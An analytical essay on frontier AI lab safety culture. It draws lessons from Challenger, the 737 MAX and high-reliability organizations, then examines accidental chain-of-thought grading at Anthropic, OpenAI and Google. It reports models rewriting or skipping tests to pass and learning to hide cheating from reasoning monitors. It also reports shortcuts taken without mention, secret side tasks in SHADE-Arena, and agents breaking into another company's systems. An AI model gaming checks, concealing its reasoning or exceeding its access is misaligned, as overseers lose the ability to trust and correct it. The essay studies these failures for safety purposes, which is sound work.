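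Goals are harder to agree on at a lab. The purpose of air traffic control is to keep planes apart, and a peacetime carrier can cancel training flights in bad weather without losing much, though it has to take more risks in wartime. A frontier lab exists to build capable models, usually in competition with other labs, so safety limits how it may pursue its purpose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, offers some evidence of how companies handle this. It scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies and gave eight of them 10% or less for risk culture. Commitments to let staff speak up varied widely, and Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 arguably had the strongest. But it scored documents, which may leave out things a company does and promise things it doesn't do. For example, it gave xAI 50% for risk culture, citing a statement that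 the company might survey its employees about future developments.

Of the conditions, frontier labs come closest to meeting the one on resources, since the leading labs can raise enormous sums. But the carriers needed practice time and people with spare capacity as well as money. When the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's preparation to save money, the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and Rochlin and colleagues saw higher risks to people and equipment. They described the Navy as a "can-do" organization that was reluctant to admit it was unready until matters had become serious. A well-funded lab with a fixed launch date could easily have the same problem.

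The organizations that the Berkeley team studied faced much stronger outside scrutiny than AI labs do. Roberts lists as one of their defining features that the public notices and criticizes any decline almost immediately. A blackout or a plane crash is hard to hide, but a faulty safety test can go unnoticed even inside the lab. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports a shortage of organizations qualified to inspect frontier labs, but argues from the history of product testing that enough demand could create them. It also recommends that auditors check whether staff actively search for hidden faults, not only whether a policy exists.

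Inspectors would also need to know how much risk a lab thinks remains after its precautions. In December 2025, the former ExxonMobil engineer knew of no major lab that had published anything like a concrete estimate. Outsiders can at least question Anthropic's later rating for Fable 5.1, "low rather than very low", but they can't compare it with the limit he describes for well-run refineries, which routinely accept at most very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a single source of risk will kill one person.

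### Whether the habits caused the good records

Researchers picked these organizations for their good records, which makes it hard to tell what caused those records. Other organizations may have had the same habits and failed anyway. Leveson and colleagues make this criticism, and Roberts accepts that most research in the field still uses cases chosen this way.

Roberts also acknowledges that the Berkeley team studied parts of larger organizations that may not have been typical of the whole. She cites a later failure at Pacific Gas and Electric, the utility in the study, whose gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, and killed people. The Enterprise ran onto a rock off San Diego during the research period, and Rochlin and colleagues suspected that a difficult exercise, which combined two that were usually separate, had contributed. So one unit's excellence is weak evidence about the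 others in its organization. A lab with an excellent testing team could still have a careless data team, and the test results depend on both.

Leveson and colleagues also argue that the researchers credited people with a success that was largely due to design. They say air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. Rochlin and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, saying that controllers deliberately keep a wide safety margin, with planes five miles apart. The carriers are harder to explain this way, because their crews worked on a crowded deck with very little room for error. Leveson and colleagues reply that peacetime carriers could still delay or divert planes. The shortened preparation comes closest to testing the two explanations, because risk rose when the crew practiced less on a ship whose design hadn't changed. But this was a single case, and the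 observers already believed in the value of practice, so it suggests that the habits helped but doesn't show how much.

Local authority can also cause accidents. At busy airports, pilots who sensibly abandoned a landing have come too close to planes taking off on a crossing runway. Neither the pilot nor an individual controller could see enough to prevent this, so the airports had to change their procedures or layout. Workers sometimes prevent an accident by ignoring a bad rule, but they may not know until afterward whether the rule was bad, and ignoring a good rule often causes an accident.

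Even perfect reliability would not guarantee safety. Leveson and colleagues define reliability as how consistently a part meets its specification, and safety as freedom from unacceptable losses. They point out that reactors of the Chernobyl design had a calculated average of 10,000 years between failures. Similarly, a lab's staff could run every required test without error and still release a dangerous model if the tests measure the wrong thing.

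### Which industry a lab should learn from

Some AI researchers take the five habits as a model anyway. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) builds on them to propose stricter standards of evidence, and says that extreme rigor and mindfulness can prevent disasters.

Raymond Arnold, who writes about AI safety, agreed in 2023 that labs needed this kind of culture but thought they were badly underestimating the work it would take. He considered a plan, popular among labs, to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Even if this works technically, someone must ask before every step whether the next system is safe to run, and stopping indefinitely must be a real option. Arnold thought organizations would find this very hard. Staff get around precautions that slow them down, especially if some are only for show. Managers put off announcing a pause because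 they don't know what everyone would do during it, and researchers who disagree can take their skills to a rival.

Arnold also doubted that a lab could change quickly. He cited an Iowa hospital group that reported a large fall in serious safety events after about eight years of sustained effort, in a field where everyone can see the harm and wants to avoid it. He therefore wanted labs to make organizational readiness one of their top three priorities, because anything lower would lose out to more urgent work. The evidence is thin, since Arnold was unsure what the hospital figures measured and based his recommendation of the top three on his own experience of trying to change organizations. But the obstacles he described are specific enough for a lab to act on. For example, it could decide in advance what each team would do during a pause and assure people that they would keep their jobs.

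Yoav Hollander, who helped invent testing methods for computer chips and driverless cars, replied that high-reliability organizations are the wrong model because they mostly repeat a familiar operation, whereas a lab keeps building new things. Chip and driverless-car companies also keep building new things, and a serious mistake can cost billions of dollars. They often have a separate testing team, sometimes larger than the design team, that tries to find as many important faults as possible. A driverless car might at first operate only in certain areas, weather and times of day, and the company expands those limits as it gathers evidence. Senior leaders, including the chief executive, review the evidence before each release.

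This answers the objection about stable technology, and a lab could adopt the separate testing team immediately. Hollander admitted that he was describing a somewhat idealized version, and that methods for driverless cars were still developing. He did not address the fact that a model, unlike a chip, may behave better because it has detected a test. A lab's testers therefore have to allow for the possibility of misleading results.

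Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used to work alongside engineers building missile guidance systems and space probes. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (Byrnes, February 2026) describes how such engineers work, in reply to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had urged the field to adopt other industries' practices and write detailed specifications. The engineers establish exactly what a device must do and under what conditions, and they understand it well enough to predict its performance from its parts. They then test it in ways that produce many measurements, because a mismatch with the predictions can reveal something they had missed. A component his colleagues built for the Parker Solar Probe worked the first time it entered the Sun's outer atmosphere, where nobody could have tested it beforehand.

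Byrnes argues that nobody can do this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI able to found and run an innovative company on its own. Such a system would be valuable because it does things nobody has thought of, so nobody could write down what it should do in each situation. A list of prohibitions wouldn't work either, because a capable AI could find loopholes in the wording, and developers who could make it respect the spirit of the rules wouldn't need a long list. Yet he considers the engineers' standard essential, because developers may not get a second attempt after such systems first have real power. He expects any useful specification to concern the AI's motives, and says nobody is close to having one.

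In the discussion that followed, one reader pointed out that writing long specifications for current chatbots is already a large part of labs' safety work. Another suggested aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks first. Byrnes answered that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain. Testing is therefore not enough when a system will be used in conditions very different from the test, and developers must understand the system well enough to predict what will change.

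His argument is mainly about whether a sound method exists. If a lab did have one, much of the remaining work would more closely resemble the engineering he describes, because the software around a model can have exact requirements even if the model can't. For instance, the lab can require that the reward not depend on the chain of thought and that a monitor be running on every model in use, and software can check both before work begins. A reader with experience of large computer systems warned that beyond about 99.9% reliability, each further improvement requires far more money and a far greater loss of speed, so a lab would have to decide which parts deserve the effort. It would also have to test how the parts work together. In the invented case, the data filter met its specification, but another team's script had already removed the canary strings it looked for. Sending a marked file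 through the whole process would have exposed the fault.

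## How deadlines and past success wear down safety practice

An organization with good safety habits can lose them gradually. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened at NASA before the Challenger disaster and called it normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a breach of safety norms because nothing bad has yet followed. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton et al., 2026) argues that frontier labs work under conditions that lead to the same process. It describes four mechanisms: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, warnings that don't reach the people in charge, and outside oversight that loses its independence.

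### How NASA came to accept damaged O-rings

The shuttle's booster rockets were built from steel segments, and each joint between segments was sealed by two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in 1986, found that neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. But in a 1977 test, the joint opened slightly under pressure when it should have closed, which loosened the seal. A NASA engineer, Leon Ray, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". He then wrote two memos, in 1978 and 1979, which his branch chief signed. The first warned of "catastrophic failure", and the commission found no reply to the memos.

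On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a main O-ring in a booster joint. This was the worst damage ever found to a main ring in that type of joint, but nobody mentioned it at the top-level review before the next flight. As later flights damaged more rings, NASA and Thiokol increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable. In 1985, after gas got past a main ring and eroded its backup, NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying with the problem unresolved. The booster project's manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived it six times in a row before Challenger's last flight.

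The people involved had reasons for continuing. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who later argued against the launch, told the commission that he had a "comfort basis" for flying under normal conditions. Bench tests had shown that the rings kept contact during the first fraction of a second after ignition.

Officials expected a temperature of about 26°F when Challenger was due to launch on January 28, 1986. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at any previous launch. NASA officials challenged this. The engineers couldn't prove that a colder launch would be unsafe, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven astronauts. Barkett and colleagues point out that NASA had reversed the burden of proof. It had once required evidence that a flight was safe, but now anyone who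 wanted to stop a flight had to show that it was dangerous.

This was an execution failure, because NASA kept waiving a sound safeguard, the launch constraint. Vaughan argues that the managers sincerely believed the launch was safe, after years of information supporting that belief. If she is right, threatening to punish people for knowingly endangering lives would have done little good, because nobody thought they were doing so.

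### How Boeing came to certify its own aircraft

Boeing developed the 737 MAX, a version of its existing 737 with larger engines, to compete with a new Airbus model. Updating the 737 was faster and cheaper than designing a new plane, and it spared airlines expensive simulator training. The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down in rare situations. During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and let it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor data made the software push the nose down repeatedly, and two planes crashed.

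The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was supposed to check Boeing's work, but Boeing employees acting as FAA representatives did much of the safety analysis. Barkett and colleagues cite a congressional investigation which found that FAA managers had also overruled their own engineers. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, Boeing also told regulators that the system's good performance on a military tanker was sufficient evidence, although the airliner's version had important differences. A lab could make the same mistake by treating an earlier model's safety record as sufficient evidence for a more capable successor.

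### Rushed testing and departing staff

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave people to test new models. Eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, told the newspaper they had "just days" for work that would normally take months (TechBriefly, 2025). Testers had six months with the earlier GPT-4 and found some of its concerning capabilities only after two. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a tester who thought the company should have been growing more cautious. Sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

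OpenAI said it still used human testers, but that a growing set of automated tests could keep pace with faster releases. This could be true for dangers that testers already know how to look for, but it is less reassuring about the kind that took two months to find in GPT-4. The testers' accounts are anonymous and don't identify a danger that OpenAI missed, so they are good evidence of deadline pressure but weaker evidence that safety suffered.

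OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 that month without a safety report, according to EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*. The company said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, so it didn't need a report. That may have been reasonable, but a company that decides for itself which models count as frontier can skip a report without breaking its own rule.

Public criticism from staff grew in the autumn of 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both companies of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety (Huamani 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of employees, but key staff still at Anthropic, who had more to lose by speaking, publicly endorsed his warning (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher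 resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

David Robinson, who had overseen OpenAI's safety reports for 12 model launches, announced in October that he had left. He said the company was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next" (Reuters, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, 2026). A spokesperson replied that OpenAI pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra the same week, after it failed OpenAI's own safety tests.

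The shelved launch shows that OpenAI doesn't always put deadlines first. That doesn't resolve Robinson's complaint about the care taken on other launches, which he was well placed to judge. Leaders of both companies have acknowledged that the pace is a problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the plan. That fits Coxon's description of a race, since a company under no competitive pressure could slow down by itself.

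### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Barkett and colleagues argue that successful releases give labs false assurance. A model passes its tests, nothing terrible happens, and the lab takes this as proof that both the model and the tests were good. Anyone who wants stricter tests for the next model then has to argue against a clean record. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi adds that precautions can stop working when a new model differs sharply from the last, so a developer who waits for visible harm will respond too late.

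OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes how the company's pre-release tests missed failures in a model trained to work on long tasks. Staff saw these failures during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access.

OpenAI stopped and changed its tests, whereas NASA responded to unexpected O-ring damage by widening its definition of acceptable damage. So the case isn't an example of a lab ignoring a warning, but it does show why a clean test result is poor evidence about a new kind of model. OpenAI took the experience as support for iterative deployment, its practice of releasing stronger and stronger models and correcting the faults found in use. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture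 Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's objection that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable.

### Warnings that don't reach the people in charge

Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the loss of information through the ordinary division of work, without anyone hiding it. The senior managers responsible for Challenger's launch didn't know about the constraint on the boosters or the six waivers. The commission found several inches of paperwork certifying that the shuttle was ready to fly, with no mention of the O-rings.

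Even a direct warning could fail to reach the people deciding whether to launch. After Thiokol first raised its concerns by telephone the day before the launch, one NASA official thought the company was recommending a delay. Another, Stanley Reinartz, thought it was only raising questions and decided not to tell the managers above him. The commission considered it highly unlikely that those managers would have launched if they had known all the facts.

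Outsiders rarely see how information moves inside a lab. The warnings missed before OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 are more direct evidence of how it moves than the departures of safety researchers that Barkett and colleagues cite. A resignation usually shows that someone disagreed with the leadership, not that the leadership was uninformed.

Fear can also keep people quiet. Bot Mutiny mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Companies have good reasons to protect secrets, and the reports don't connect the dismissals to Robinson's resignation or show that the researchers were dismissed for raising concerns. But staff who suspect retaliation may keep their own concerns to themselves. Sailors on the Navy's carriers could report danger without fearing retaliation.

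### Labs as their own inspectors

Barkett and colleagues think weak outside oversight may be the most advanced of the four mechanisms in AI. Labs write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean, much as Boeing did for the FAA. Boeing took decades to reach that position, as an established regulator came to trust it too much, whereas frontier labs started there because they have never had a regulator with comparable powers.

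A lab can also rewrite its own policy. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, reports that in February 2026, under competitive pressure, Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safeguards for more capable models.

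A series of such changes can amount to drift even if each one is an open decision and not an execution failure. Mulloy's waivers were formal decisions too. Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish drift from learning: a lab that is learning should change its policy when new safety evidence appears, while one that is drifting should loosen it when competitors act. OpenAI's clause is explicitly about competitors, but one clause and Voss's brief account of Anthropic are not enough to judge which is happening. That would require comparing the dates of every policy revision at several labs with the dates of new safety evidence and competitors' actions.

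### Disasters chosen in hindsight

Barkett and colleagues selected Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They concede that these cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalized deviance in all five industries it covered, including rail and healthcare. This makes it more likely that labs have the problem too. But if normalized deviance is common even in organizations that never have a catastrophe, finding it at a lab is little help in estimating the chance of a catastrophe there.

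They also concede that one would expect companies learning under difficult conditions to lose staff and revise policies too. They add that AI labs discuss their own dangers far more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, although awareness may not help much if the pressures stay the same.

Hindsight makes the old warnings look clearer than they were. *Power to Explore*, a NASA history, reports that the commission on the Challenger accident blamed managers for failing to prevent a "predictable accident". But the commission knew which part had failed and could trace the problem back through nine years of documents. On the afternoon before the launch, managers discussed what the cold might do to water drains, emergency showers and the fire suppression system. Nobody at that meeting raised the O-rings, and the managers could not have known then that the drains would not matter.

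Still, Ray's memos identified the joint and the possible catastrophe before the shuttle first flew, so they can't be dismissed as hindsight. A lab could create similar evidence by having staff record now which known faults worry them most and what they expect to happen. Investigators could then compare those predictions with later events, including the many cases in which nothing went wrong.

### Giving objections more force

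Barkett and colleagues' main remedy is to separate safety staff from the managers who set release dates, and to let safety staff delay a release even if those managers object. The Challenger record partly supports this. The commission learned that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference the night before the launch, and that none sat on the team making key decisions during the countdown. This shows that NASA's safety staff had little influence, but not that a stronger safety office would have stopped the launch. The FAA's engineers didn't work for Boeing, but their own managers overruled them, so the power to stop a release matters at least as much as the separation.

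They would also require managers to answer safety objections in writing, and let objectors take a dispute outside the chain of command. Ray's unanswered memos support this. But in 1980 a NASA committee asked for full-scale tests of the joint, including motor firings at temperatures down to 40°F, and according to the commission, NASA replied in writing that tests already completed or under way were enough. A rule that only requires a reply could have produced the same dismissal, so someone outside the project needs to judge whether the reply is adequate.

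Barkett and colleagues want staff to imagine, before each release, that it has gone badly and to write down the decisions that could have caused this. They also want a lab to move to a wider release only when it has positive evidence of safety. This would put the burden of proof on showing that the release is safe, as NASA originally did with its launches. Nobody can prove that a model is completely safe, so the lab would have to decide before seeing the results how much evidence is enough. Otherwise, a deadline could influence that decision.

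Proposed safeguards outside the labs include evaluators whose access and funding don't depend on the developer, anonymous reporting without blame, and an investigator modeled on the US National Transportation Safety Board. The board is independent of both the FAA and the industry, and it publishes its findings in full. Some labs now work more with outside evaluators, though largely on terms the labs agree to.

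Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, also look to aviation, where developers must document their software throughout its life so that regulators can audit it. They argue that this has helped innovation by making legal liability more predictable. Yet the same industry produced the 737 MAX. The paper also cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where people followed formal procedures but overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge". Documentation helps only if its readers are willing to find problems and able to act on them.

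None of this comes from a lab that tried the remedies. Barkett and colleagues warn that new rules alone are unlikely to be enough, because drift happens while people are following the rules. A lab could run a modest test by giving its safety staff a binding veto over some releases and recording how often they used it and whether managers bypassed it.

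## A known training mistake that recurred at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Frontier labs try to avoid chain-of-thought grading, which means letting a model's written reasoning affect its reward. By March 2025, researchers at OpenAI had shown in experiments that this can teach a model to hide its misbehavior. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each disclosed that they had graded the reasoning by accident. These disclosures are better evidence of execution failures than resignations or anonymous complaints, because the labs described and quantified their own errors.

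### How grading can teach a model to hide its reasoning

Suppose a coding model is trained to repair a program and gets a reward of 1 whenever the program passes a set of tests. Honest attempts pass three times in ten, so they earn 0.3 on average. Rewriting the tests so that they always pass earns 1 every time. If the scoring software checks only the result, nothing in training discourages the model from stating this plan in its reasoning before carrying it out. Now suppose the software also checks the reasoning and gives 0 to any attempt that mentions cheating. Open cheating then earns nothing and honest work still earns 0.3, but cheating without mentioning it earns 1, so the model learns to cheat and leave the cheating out of its reasoning.

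In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues first measured how useful ungraded reasoning is for catching cheating. While OpenAI was training a frontier model, the model found two tricks that worked on nearly every programming task: ending the program before all the tests had run, and making the software skip them. The researchers had GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, look for cheating. It caught 95% of these tricks when it could read the reasoning, but 60% when it saw only the model's actions and final answers.

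Baker and colleagues then trained a smaller model with a monitor's verdict on its reasoning as part of the reward. At first, the model solved more tasks and cheated no more than one trained without the monitor. With further training, though, it learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and cheat anyway. Baker and colleagues warned that developers would find it hard to tell when a model had reached this point, and recommended not basing rewards on the chain of thought, even if the resulting model was slightly weaker or more expensive.

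In that experiment, the researchers deliberately graded the reasoning, using a monitor designed to look for cheating. In an accident, an ordinary grader receives the reasoning in some fraction of the training. The harm then depends on how much the reasoning changes the grader's scores and how much of the training those scores influence, and both are hard to measure afterward.

### Anthropic's errors, from Opus 4 to Mythos 5

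The first known case at Anthropic involved Claude Opus 4. Redwood Research attributes it to unclear priorities, because Anthropic apparently hadn't settled whether it wanted to avoid grading the reasoning. That makes it a doubtful example of an execution failure, in which a lab misapplies a safeguard it has decided to use. Leaving the decision unclear is still an organizational fault.

Anthropic disclosed that a technical error in training Claude Opus 4.6 had exposed the model's reasoning to graders in fewer than 0.01% of episodes (complete attempts at a task), mostly near the end of training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have responded by reworking its development process, at least enough to prevent the same mistake from happening again.

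In April 2026, Anthropic reported a second technical error, which had given the reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The error had also affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had therefore found a tiny fault in the training of Opus 4.6 but missed this larger one, which went on to affect the much more capable Mythos Preview.

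Anthropic revised its estimates in an August 2026 report, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. It now put the share of affected episodes at 5.1% for Mythos Preview and 0.2% for Opus 4.6. It had also found exposed reasoning in the training of four later models, affecting 1.4% of episodes for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8, and 2.7% each for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic admitted that it had found more sources of the problem after believing it had removed almost all of them. For that reason, thezvi treats the new figures as lower bounds and doubts that the problem is fully fixed.

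The harm from this error is harder to establish than the error itself. If a grader checks only whether a spreadsheet contains the right total, including the reasoning in its input has no effect. But in some of the affected episodes, the graders included preference models, which are trained to score responses by how desirable they seem. A preference model could easily give a lower score to an attempt that states a plan to cheat.

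In April, Anthropic said it didn't know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but one result gave it some concern. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without giving itself away. When earlier models wrote long chains of thought, they succeeded about 0% of the time, while Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. By August, according to thezvi, Anthropic believed the exposure had substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview through the chain of thought, although it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful.

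The SHADE-Arena result is weak evidence by itself, because Mythos Preview was also far more capable than its predecessors and might have become better at keeping secrets anyway. Training a second copy without the error would show which explanation is right, but would be very expensive. Anthropic tested whether the model was hiding information in the wording of its reasoning by replacing the reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, so it evidently wasn't hiding information that way, but the test can't detect what a model has learned to leave out of its reasoning.

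### OpenAI's automated scan

When Redwood criticized Anthropic, it praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same mistake as Anthropic. It had built a system to detect chain-of-thought grading automatically, and a scan of past training runs showed that graders had seen the reasoning of several models in the GPT-5 series, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. OpenAI had released some of the affected models before it found the error. Redwood had based its praise partly on how openly OpenAI's models discussed misbehavior, which turned out to be a poor guide to how OpenAI had trained them.

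OpenAI then looked for damage and found no clear sign of it. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (RL is reinforcement learning) examines the evidence. OpenAI's researchers found no easily measurable difference between the rewards that graders gave with and without access to the reasoning. A score for how well a monitor can detect a model's behavior from its reasoning also stayed fairly constant through the affected parts of training. The researchers repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and confirmed that the score was unaffected, but they did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

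OpenAI also ran experiments to see how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one involved more graded samples than any released model had received, and the properties the researchers measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, didn't change substantially.

Redwood largely agreed with OpenAI's conclusion. It said the investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about using these models. Its remaining doubts are mostly about effects too rare for OpenAI's measurements to detect. For example, two graders that never see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time because their instructions differ slightly. With that much noise, OpenAI couldn't rule out that seeing the reasoning changes 1% of the grades.

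To show how a rare effect could matter, Redwood imagines that GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a goal of seeking power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and that the grader lowered the reward only in those. The affected grader was used in about 1.5% of episodes, so this would happen in about 15 of every million episodes. Over a long enough training run, the model could still learn to stop mentioning the goal while keeping it. The rest of its reasoning would look the same, so the monitoring score wouldn't change.

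Such weak pressure could still matter if there was enough training, but OpenAI keeps the amount secret for commercial reasons. Redwood suggests that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens (word fragments). Even 1% of the affected 1.5% would then be 1.5 billion tokens, possibly more training than in almost any published study of how grading changes a model's reasoning. OpenAI's experiments partly address this concern, but a model might stop mentioning bad goals before it changes its tone. Redwood tentatively estimated a chance of about 3% that the grading had taught these models to leave out misaligned goals or something similarly worrying.

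Even then, a monitor would probably notice if the model planned something damaging, because the model would have to work out the plan in writing. OpenAI would mainly lose early evidence that the model had dangerous goals. That loss could be serious, because the company might use the model's outputs to train later models or trust it with more important work.

The review also shows how much outsiders depend on a lab's cooperation. OpenAI gave Redwood Research a draft and added answers to Redwood's most important questions, but OpenAI staff still dismissed some possibilities for reasons they couldn't share. Redwood found the case reasonable if readers trust OpenAI to have reported fairly, and unconvincing if they suspect it of choosing favorable evidence. The repeated training of GPT-5.4 Instant is the best single piece of evidence because it compares two versions of the same model, but that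 test could also miss a rare omission.

### What happened in Google's training run

Google's case is the clearest evidence of harm, although it involved the least important model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut-taking penalty to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. Google later analyzed it to estimate the effects of grading the reasoning.

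*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, language openly discussing shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its actual solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in its solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the model was taking about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts by the end. Someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the penalty was working.

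In a comparable Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model continued to mention shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the silence, which matches what Baker and colleagues had found in a deliberate experiment. The comparison doesn't show how much damage occurred at Anthropic or OpenAI, where the graders had other purposes and saw the reasoning in only a small share of episodes. Google cited the run as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

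Cheng adds that a lab may not be able to detect such damage when it releases a model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought than any current model, but nobody knew this when it came out because the test for it didn't exist yet. The result doesn't show why the model has this ability, and accidental grading is only one possible cause.

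### How many checks would have found the errors

Redwood thinks the larger error at Anthropic would have been easy to find. Someone could have picked 100 episodes at random and looked at exactly what the grader received. If a fraction *p* of episodes has a fault, checking *n* random episodes will find at least one faulty episode with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 100 checks, that probability is more than 99.9% if the fault is in 8% of episodes, but about 1% if it is in 0.01% of them.

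The same formula gives the following results for the errors that the labs disclosed:

| Error | Share of episodes | Chance that 100 checks find it | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April estimate | 8% | Over 99.9% | 36 |
| Mythos Preview, August estimate | 5.1% | 99.5% | 58 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% | 110 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Opus 4.6, August estimate | 0.2% | 18% | About 1,500 |
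| Opus 4.6, first disclosed error | Under 0.01% | Under 1% | At least 30,000 |

Redwood Research estimated that noticing the larger error when it first occurred, in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, should have taken a few person-hours. The August figures make this look too low for Opus 4.6, because the fault affected only 0.2% of episodes and a check of 100 would probably have missed it. But checking 1,500 episodes at a minute each would take 25 hours, which is still very little work for a company training a frontier model. The estimate does hold for Mythos Preview, where 58 checks would probably have been enough.

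The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognizes the fault. A reviewer who overlooks half the faulty episodes would still have a 98% chance of catching an 8% error in 100 checks. But a reviewer who doesn't know that graders must not see the reasoning could read thousands of episodes and report nothing wrong. That may have been part of the problem at Anthropic, given the earlier confusion over Opus 4. Redwood guesses that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for making sure every task kept the reasoning hidden. Redwood calls this wild speculation, but the guess is consistent with an error confined to three areas of work.

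If the fault does come from how a team builds its tasks, a lab can find it more efficiently by checking a few episodes from every set of tasks than by drawing from the whole pool. It could also check more episodes from the end of training, where Redwood thinks even a small error may have a large influence on the final model. People can't read enough episodes to find the rarest errors, so the lab needs software for those. Redwood suggests changing only the reasoning in a saved episode and seeing whether the reward changes. Graders can give slightly different scores to identical work, so the software would have to look for differences larger than that variation.

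Redwood estimated that a process for catching faulty tasks before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up. OpenAI's scanner shows that a lab can automate at least part of this work, though OpenAI built it only after training the affected models. A simpler precaution would be to remove the reasoning from every episode before it reaches any grader, unless someone has approved an exception.

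Redwood also cautioned against judging all of Anthropic's safety work by these errors. Protecting the chain of thought wasn't a top priority, because Anthropic's case that its models were safe didn't rely much on reading their reasoning. Redwood believed that the company took more care over the measures it did rely on. Later disclosures weaken that defense. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse in a safeguard against one of the main dangers that Anthropic assesses. The company also found that misconfigured filters had let transcripts of models deceiving their trainers into its training data for several generations of models, even though it had already found that problem once and tried to fix it. These cases show that Anthropic's lapses weren't limited to low-priority safeguards, though they don't show how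 often it gets such things right.

### How later models could inherit the problem

Fixing the reward code doesn't necessarily undo the error's effects, because labs train new models partly on the outputs of old ones. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned to imitate transcripts from previous Claude models. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to some whose training had encouraged them to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic says this is the main indirect pressure it knows of on Mythos Preview's reasoning. A habit of leaving things out could therefore pass through several generations of models, even if graders never saw the later models' reasoning.

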